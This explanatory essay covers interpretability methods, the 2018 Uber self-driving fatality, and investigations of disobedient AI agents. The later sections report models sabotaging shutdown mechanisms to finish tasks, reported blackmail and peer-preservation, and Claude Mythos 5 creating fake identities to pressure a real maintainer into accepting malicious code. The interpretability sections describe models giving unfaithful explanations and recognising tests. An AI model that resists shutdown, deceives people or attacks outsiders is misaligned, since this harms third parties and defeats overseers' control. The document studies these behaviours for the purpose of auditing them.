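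They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through whatever adjustments to its weights gave right answers.

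A textbook answer to a question about addition is harmless, but the mismatch can be more serious. In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it cannot do directly. The prompt included the answer a person had already worked out, which was 4. In its written working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its working to reach that one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation, and a misleading suggestion did not change its result.

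Anyone who investigates a system by reading its stated reasons therefore needs another way to check them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, though it cites evidence that special training can make a model's reports about itself more accurate.

### Where the graphs run out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They say that even in those cases they uncovered only a small fraction of the mechanism.

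Some of the gaps concern the questions people want answered. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In the cosine example, the graph shows that the model used the suggested answer, but not why it attended to the suggestion.

The graphs also contain only active features, so they cannot explain why something failed to happen. A disguised request once got Claude 3.5 Haiku to start explaining how to make a bomb. The graph showed what had produced the words, but not why the refusal features had stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that the model had recognised the word "bomb" without connecting it to a request for instructions. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, the model could refuse at once. But they had to form the guess themselves by comparing this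 case with others.

For similar reasons, a search that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing suspicious is there. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss a dangerous computation.

### From activations to prose

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in English without building the graph. In this paper, an activation is the whole list of numbers that one layer holds for one token.

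The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from those passages alone. The researchers train the reconstructor by correcting its errors. They train the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, rewarding it more the closer the reconstruction is to the original, without checking whether the passages are true.

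The score for the pair is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This loop doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that starting point. Paraphrasing the passages or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their meaning.

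Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot couplet on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the passages mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the passages. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Such edits worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

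The method has also helped diagnose a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The passages mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested that language. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

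Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes a test in which an AI auditor had to discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the passages, and in fewer than 3% when it had only other interpretability tools.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) describes the method as common in audits of models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, researchers used it to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

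The passages often contain false details. One passage for the carrot couplet quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Claims about general themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

Later work has reduced such errors. Bazzani and Mossing, working with the small open model Qwen3-8B, added a brief final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they trained the model this way for longer, the passages became vague. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first recover the original text from the activation, then have a separate model answer questions about that text, which people can inspect. Their method recovered up to 17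 percentage points more of the gist and 9 more of the detail than the best earlier one.

### Is a prose reading still a trace?

An English passage describing an activation is not part of the operation trace, though the activation itself is. The passage describes a single state in a single layer, not the steps that lead to the next state. It is written by a second language model, the verbaliser, whose own workings nobody has traced. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box and accept that no one can tell which part of an activation led to which words.

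Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction score shows only that a text picks out the right activation. They imagine a text which claims first that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If someone replaced the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words shifted the reconstruction, whether or not they were true. An intervention could distinguish the claim about bad news from the claim about social class, because they predict different effects.

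*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that researchers treat good reconstruction as a test of faithfulness, although the training objective does not force the text to be faithful.

The intervention that changed the rabbit to a mouse may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the passages and applied the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the passages had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally represent the instructions, or be a disposition towards a certain output. The original behaviour was also fragile and did not seem to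 occur when people used the model through Anthropic's public interface.

The verbaliser's training may partly explain why its passages read like reports of thoughts. The initial summaries came from a prompt about what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where a text breaks off, so the verbaliser learned this way of writing before it received any reward for reconstruction.

This matters most where no independent check is available. Anthropic reports that the passages showed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. Its answers hardly ever mentioned this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such signs generally became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary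 use, but they think it could be a response to artificial wording or formatting rather than a belief about being tested. They also fear that regulators will treat a passage as testimony, or take the absence of one as proof that the model did nothing wrong.

Bazzani and Mossing found a limit that bears on the question "why this rather than that?". They showed Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer, followed by one in which it marked a wrong answer. Removing the square corrected some of the model's mistakes on the last question but not others. They asked a judge to use the passages to tell the two kinds of mistake apart. The judge's accuracy stopped improving early in the training, and none of their changes to the method raised it. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

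### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain such models completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that they should. Gao, who works at OpenAI, compares partial methods to fixing software by switching settings until it runs, without knowing why the fix works or when it will stop working. Gao also expects a real understanding of today's models to be more useful than partial methods for future models, which may be very different.

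Gao proposes two measures of success. For features, researchers should be able to replace a model's real activations with ones predicted from the features' written explanations, without making the model perform worse. For circuits, the parts researchers identify should be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these measures, so he recommends starting with weaker versions and tightening them.

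The best evidence for this programme comes from models that researchers design to be readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models that OpenAI trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each part has few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. Each circuit was enough to perform its task, and removing it alone severely damaged performance.

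A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao reports that roughly similar behaviours in sparse models can be explained with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models.

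These models were specially built, so their success does not show that anyone can read an existing one. OpenAI's researchers have experimented with "bridges", which translate between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a sparse one trained alongside it. But Gao accepts that sparse training itself cannot scale up to the most advanced models, and says the approach could produce a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

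A commenter on Gao's essay thinks full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter adds that networks repair themselves. When researchers disable one part, others may take over its function, which makes it hard to establish what any part does.

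Researchers on the pragmatic side ask instead whether a tool helps with a task. Barez and colleagues describe success in this approach as doing well on a substitute for a real safety problem, such as finding a planted motive. Simple methods like rewording a prompt count if they work. The auditor's success rate rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15%, which is good evidence for this side, as is the ability to control whether a model refuses a request by editing its activations. But the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Another reader, who favours the complete programme, warns that if developers use such tools to correct their models, the models may learn to hide the signals the tools detect.

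*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) collects arguments against interpretability research as a whole and replies to them. One is that as systems grow more complex, accurate explanations of them become too complex to be useful. Potts answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. This is a reason for hope, but being able to derive every output has not yet made large models easy to understand.

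Potts conceded in August 2025 that the field had no success story in safety. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed the problem in its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit. The case of the Russian answers is now a modest success, because reading activations led researchers to the cause, although the problem again first showed in the model's behaviour.

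The two sides also tend to take for granted which parts an explanation should mention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice between neurons, features, circuits and patterns across many units as a hypothesis to test. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training and in larger models while the components that carry it out change.

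## The 2018 Uber test-car death: a second-by-second log and the question of fault

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that a division of the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

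The car logged what its software detected, predicted and planned. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, used this log to reconstruct the crash. Their timeline is in the report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its previous positions and the goal typical of its class. For example, the system generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. Using goals to predict behaviour in this way resembles Dennett's intentional stance.

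The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and treated it as new.

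| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
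| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's radar first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then suppressed emergency braking for one second, as designed. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow the car gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

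The car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph for a right turn at the next junction, following a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone who had only the speeds might mistakenly think that it had started braking for Herzberg.

### Why the car did not brake sooner

The log shows that until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had not predicted a path for Herzberg that would force the car to brake. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the history that showed she was moving across the road. The lost history was only part of the problem, because at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the classification had lasted long enough for the software to use a little history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It had assigned her the goal of a vehicle, and then that of a cyclist, but she was trying to reach the other side of the road.

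After the crash, Uber simulated the events with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. In the simulation, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because it also recognised her correctly, the result does not show how much each change mattered.

Volvo simulated the crash with its factory-fitted braking system, which Uber had switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walk across the road and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research group, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a test track with a real car and a motorised dummy.

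The one-second delay in braking probably made less difference than it seems to. Uber had limited the software to braking at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and to increasing that braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to build up, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the delay began. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that without the delay, but with the same limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph, which might have improved her chances of survival.

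### Reasons that were never in the car

The log records that the software suppressed braking, but not why Uber designed it to do so. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent hazard and make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and it gave the operator time to take over. No alert told the operator that the pause had begun. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision when the pause ended, the design also ruled out braking hard just to reduce the impact.

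Uber switched off Volvo's braking system for technical reasons. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misread the other's signals, and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should have priority.

Vasquez was alone because Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. Before then, one person watched the road and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed the company to run more test cars.

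The rule about discarding an object's history is harder to explain, because the NTSB's description gives no reason for it. Perhaps the engineers thought that positions recorded under a wrong classification would be misleading, or perhaps nobody had considered an object whose classification kept changing. The log would be the same in either case. Uber dropped the rule after the crash, so the sensors had not made it necessary.

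A complete operation trace would have the same gaps. It would contain the one-second timer but not the worry about false alarms. A long enough record would include the engineers' discussions, since those were physical events too. But that would be a record of people at Uber, and anyone searching it for the reason for the timer would have to look for what those people were trying to achieve.

### The official cause and the criminal case

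The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. She had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. In-car video showed her looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time.

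The agency also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing adequately.

The agency identifies causes but does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. If the agency and Volvo are right, the outcome would have been different if either Vasquez had been paying attention or Uber had left the factory braking system on. On Halpern's measure, Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision to switch the system off therefore each have a degree of responsibility of 1, and neither reduces the other.

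Prosecutors did not charge Uber or its officials, and the company quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, Streetsblog USA (2019) reported. Prosecutors did charge Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

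### Did the software's learning leave nobody to blame?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience acquires behaviour that its makers did not program and cannot predict, so neither they nor its operators have enough control. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that our usual ways of assigning responsibility will not cover all the harm they do.

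Part of the Tempe crash fits this argument. The NTSB notes that developers of automated driving rely on machine learning and should expect errors. No engineer could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again.

But Matthias's argument needs more than an unpredictable error. To blame Uber for failing to prepare for people crossing away from crosswalks, we need only show that it should have expected them, and the evidence for this is strong. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported meeting such pedestrians. Uber had also trained the operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but had not prepared its software to handle them.

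Uber also expected the software to misidentify things on the road, since the braking delay existed to prevent false alarms. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice-chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". The classification errors may have come from learning, but people chose the rules and safeguards that determined what happened after an error.

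Matthias's defenders could answer that this was an easy case. Suppose a trained network controls the steering directly, its developers have tested it thoroughly, and it kills someone in circumstances that no reasonable person would have thought to test. The developers knew that it would eventually make a fatal mistake, but makers of ordinary cars also know that their cars will be involved in fatal accidents, and we do not usually blame them for every death. There might then be nobody to blame. Matthias thought that the gap affected both legal and moral responsibility, but the legal part is easier to close, because strict liability could still require somebody to pay.

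### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried more about blame falling on the wrong person than about harm for which nobody is blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish calls someone a moral crumple zone if they take the blame when the system fails, even though they had little control over it, and so protect the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

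Vasquez fits this description in some ways. She was the only person convicted over the death, although the NTSB found that Uber had contributed to it. Uber had given her the task of monitoring automation for failures. Discussing research on such monitoring, the agency wrote that "humans are very poor at this task", and they get worse as the automation gets better. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. Uber also had reason to know about the problem, because it had found 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones in the eleven months to February 2018. Supervisors still rarely checked the video from inside the cars.

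However, Vasquez had much more control than Elish's idea implies. Her job was to prevent this kind of crash, and she probably could have done so, but she was watching a television show against company rules. It is therefore hard to see her as a scapegoat for something beyond her control. Elish's idea applies better to how the blame was distributed, because the law punished only Vasquez, for not watching the road, even though the system depended so heavily on one person watching it.

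A more recent case had a different result. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla argued that the driver was to blame. The same argument had worked in an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. But Benavides Leon was a bystander, and the court held before trial that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

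In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the case as still pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit when it last updated its summary in July 2026.

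Unlike Halpern's degrees, the jury's percentages have to add up to 100, so assigning more responsibility to the maker means assigning less to the driver. But the verdict shows that a court can find a distracted driver mainly responsible without excusing the company that designed the system.

### Whose goals was the car pursuing?

In *Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Elena Popa accepts that AI systems can be autonomous in the sense of identifying or pursuing goals. But she argues that they depend on human goals and values built into their design, so an account of their agency must include those goals. She concludes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, and that anyone assigning responsibility should examine the social and moral choices behind a system's design and use.

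This fits the Tempe crash well. Described on its own, the car was following a route and trying to avoid both collisions and violent braking over false alarms. Uber decided how to balance those last two aims, and it chose to rely on Vasquez when they conflicted. Describing the car as an agent with its own priorities leaves out the people who set them.

Popa's account is harder to apply when a system pursues a goal that nobody chose, as when the maze network learned to head for the corner. The designers' goal explains why they trained the network, but not why the mouse ran past the cheese. The designers also chose the training mazes, but whether they are at fault for that depends on whether they should have noticed that the cheese and the corner coincided in them.

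## Two investigations of AI agents that disobeyed: which goal or belief made the difference

Uber's engineers wrote their car's aims into its software, so investigators of the Tempe crash could find out what those aims were. Developers train language models rather than writing aims into them, and when a model disobeys an instruction, people can disagree about what it was aiming at. These disagreements arise most often over AI agents, which here means language models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and using other software.

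In two recent cases, investigators had complete transcripts, including the model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working through a problem before it acts. But a model's account of its reasoning can differ from what it actually did, as with 36 + 59, so reading the transcripts could not settle which goal or belief made the difference. Investigators learned more by editing the text the model was working from and running the model again. Such an edit can change the model's information about its instructions, its situation or the people affected, so it works as an intervention on a possible goal or belief. Editing the text requires no access to the model's activations, but it also doesn't show which activations are responsible.

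### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted shutdown to finish their tasks. The rates varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instructions. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

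These models may have disobeyed because training gave them a drive to survive. They may instead have been confused about which instruction took priority, because they were told both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not do both.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting problems until it received "Done", and then submit all its answers. The shutdown warning arrived with the third problem, so a model that obeyed could never submit its answers. The researchers ran each version below 1,000 times.

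| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the instructions | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and require the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions give shutdown priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

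The 7% figure overstates how defiant Gemini was. Google DeepMind's researchers counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini was often trying to submit its answers early, save its work or find out what the shutdown command would do.

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a survival drive. If Gemini had been protecting itself, it should have resisted somewhat when threatened with being wiped and replaced, and also when the shutdown came after the answers were in. It resisted only when it had unfinished work to lose. OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

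However, a weak preference for survival could have contributed to the resistance in the first two versions and been outweighed by obedience in the others. Google DeepMind accepts that its results do not rule this out. A better test would be to interrupt the task without threatening the model, for example by withdrawing the remaining problems, and see whether it resisted just as often.

The third version also doesn't isolate the effect of the priority instruction. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so they also told it to keep requesting problems. Some of the improvement may have come from that second instruction.

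Gemini's chain of thought supports the task-based explanation. Whenever it failed to comply in the second version, it had written that it needed to finish or at least avoid losing its progress. But it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures in the first version and 89% of the much smaller number in the second. A model may not react to a threat it treats as possibly fake, so the threat to wipe the model is weaker evidence than the 100% suggests.

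### Confused, or unwilling to stop?

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which did not always end the resistance. When Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own set-up, that wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's. The researchers concluded that models are very sensitive to how people phrase instructions, and that the danger lies more in accidents that neither the user nor the model intended than in models pursuing their own agenda.

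That conclusion fits Gemini better than it fits some other models. An instruction not to interfere with a shutdown might not say whether it outranks other instructions, but it is hard to read as permission to interfere. A model that disobeys it 97% of the time is probably not just unsure what the user wants. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. This was unexpected because the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules, is meant to carry more weight than a user's message.

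According to ScienceAlert, Palisade's researchers think the cause is more likely to be a drive to complete the assigned task than a survival drive, and that this drive continues to operate even when the model has been told to allow a shutdown. Their spokesperson, Petr Lebedev, pointed out that there was no line of code they could change to alter the behaviour directly. Uber's engineers, by contrast, could delete the rule about discarding an object's history.

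The two teams therefore agree more than their descriptions suggest. Both think the models interfered because they were trying to finish the maths. The teams disagree about whether a clear enough instruction reliably outweighs that aim. The evidence indicates that this depends on the model and the wording of the instruction.

### Narrow and general self-preservation

A commenter on Google DeepMind's report objected that wanting to finish a task is not an alternative explanation to self-preservation. A system can't achieve its goals once it is shut down, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. Researchers call such aims instrumentally convergent, because they help achieve many other goals. In the commenter's view, Gemini followed exactly the reasoning that people worry about, and the clearer instructions merely outweighed it. The commenter doubted that developers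 could write an instruction against every harmful means a future system might find.

One of the researchers replied by distinguishing two kinds of self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model sees that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing a particular task, and resists for as long as that remains true. In the general kind, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. The experiments showed only the narrow kind and gave no evidence for the general kind, though they did not rule it out.

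The commenter answered that the concern had always been this narrow kind of self-preservation, because a model that protects itself for the sake of one task need only apply the same reasoning to other tasks to protect itself for their sake too.

The evidence from these experiments supports the researcher, since resistance disappeared when the task was complete. The commenter is mainly predicting how more capable systems will behave, which the experiments can't test. But the commenter's point does show that "it was only trying to finish its work" is itself an explanation in terms of goals, and that a system can resist its operators without wanting to survive.

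Other findings may be harder to explain by the model's task. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* groups together reports of models that resisted retraining, used blackmail when threatened with replacement, or protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. If no task depended on protecting the other model, the narrow explanation doesn't cover that behaviour. But each reported behaviour needs the kind of test run on Gemini, which removed the suspected motive and left everything else unchanged.

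### Real people outside the test

The second case involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters.

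AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

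AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent's goal of completing its task, since nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The task was also sometimes harder than AISI intended. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, which made an honest solution very difficult or impossible. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went outside the test even though it had the instructions it needed.

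During the worst run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggests an innocent explanation. Cyber tests often include invented characters, and the model may have taken the maintainer for one. If so, it was pursuing the goal AISI had given it and went wrong because of a false belief.

### Sixteen corrections

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Their method used the summaries that agents write during long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so from time to time the agent summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The summary is then the model's main source of information about what has happened, and investigators can edit it.

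Järviniemi and colleagues proceeded in four steps.

1. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones.

2. They added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence that the maintainer was real, for example that the account had existed long before the exercise. Others stated outright that the maintainer was outside the scope of the test and that the attack would affect real people.

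3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program invented realistic responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet.

4. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summary and asked it direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

They repeated this 25 times for each of nine versions of the summary, which had 0, 2, 4 and up to 16 clarifications. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope, and such answers became more common as the number rose. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it went on to prepare for or attempt an attack in every run.

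Investigators largely removed the model's supposed belief that the maintainer was invented, as far as one can tell from its answers, but the attack continued. The belief therefore fails the first test for a difference-making cause.

As with Gemini and the shutdown, a direct order changed the behaviour far more than the facts that made the order sensible. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the agent's summary ordering the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They found even three worrying, though they note that such orders would normally come from a user or developer, not from the agent's own summary.

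One of the clarifications stated that no machine in the test network used the maintainer's software, so tampering with it would not lead to the flag. This also raises a problem for AISI's explanation that the agent was simply trying to complete its task, because a rational agent that wanted the flag and believed the clarification would have tried something else. Perhaps Mythos 5 did not believe it, or perhaps it was continuing a plan that was already under way and still listed among its next steps. The experiment tested the model's beliefs about its target much more thoroughly than its goals. Every version left the task and most of the plan in place, so the results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

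Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. This result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

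### What the models wrote about harm

A model might answer a question about harm correctly but never consider harm while working. In the models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, the chain of thought mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked, depending on the model. The other attacking runs showed no sign that the model had considered such harm.

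They also ran a wider test with 100 invented scenarios, in which the agent started with a record of failed attempts and no attack on outsiders under way. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and no other model in more than 8%. When Mythos 5 attacked, it reasoned about real-world harm 40% of the time, the lowest rate among the models. GPT-6 Astra did so in 99% of its attacks, so reasoning about harm does not necessarily stop a model from attacking. However, GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is hard to interpret because it also usually stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

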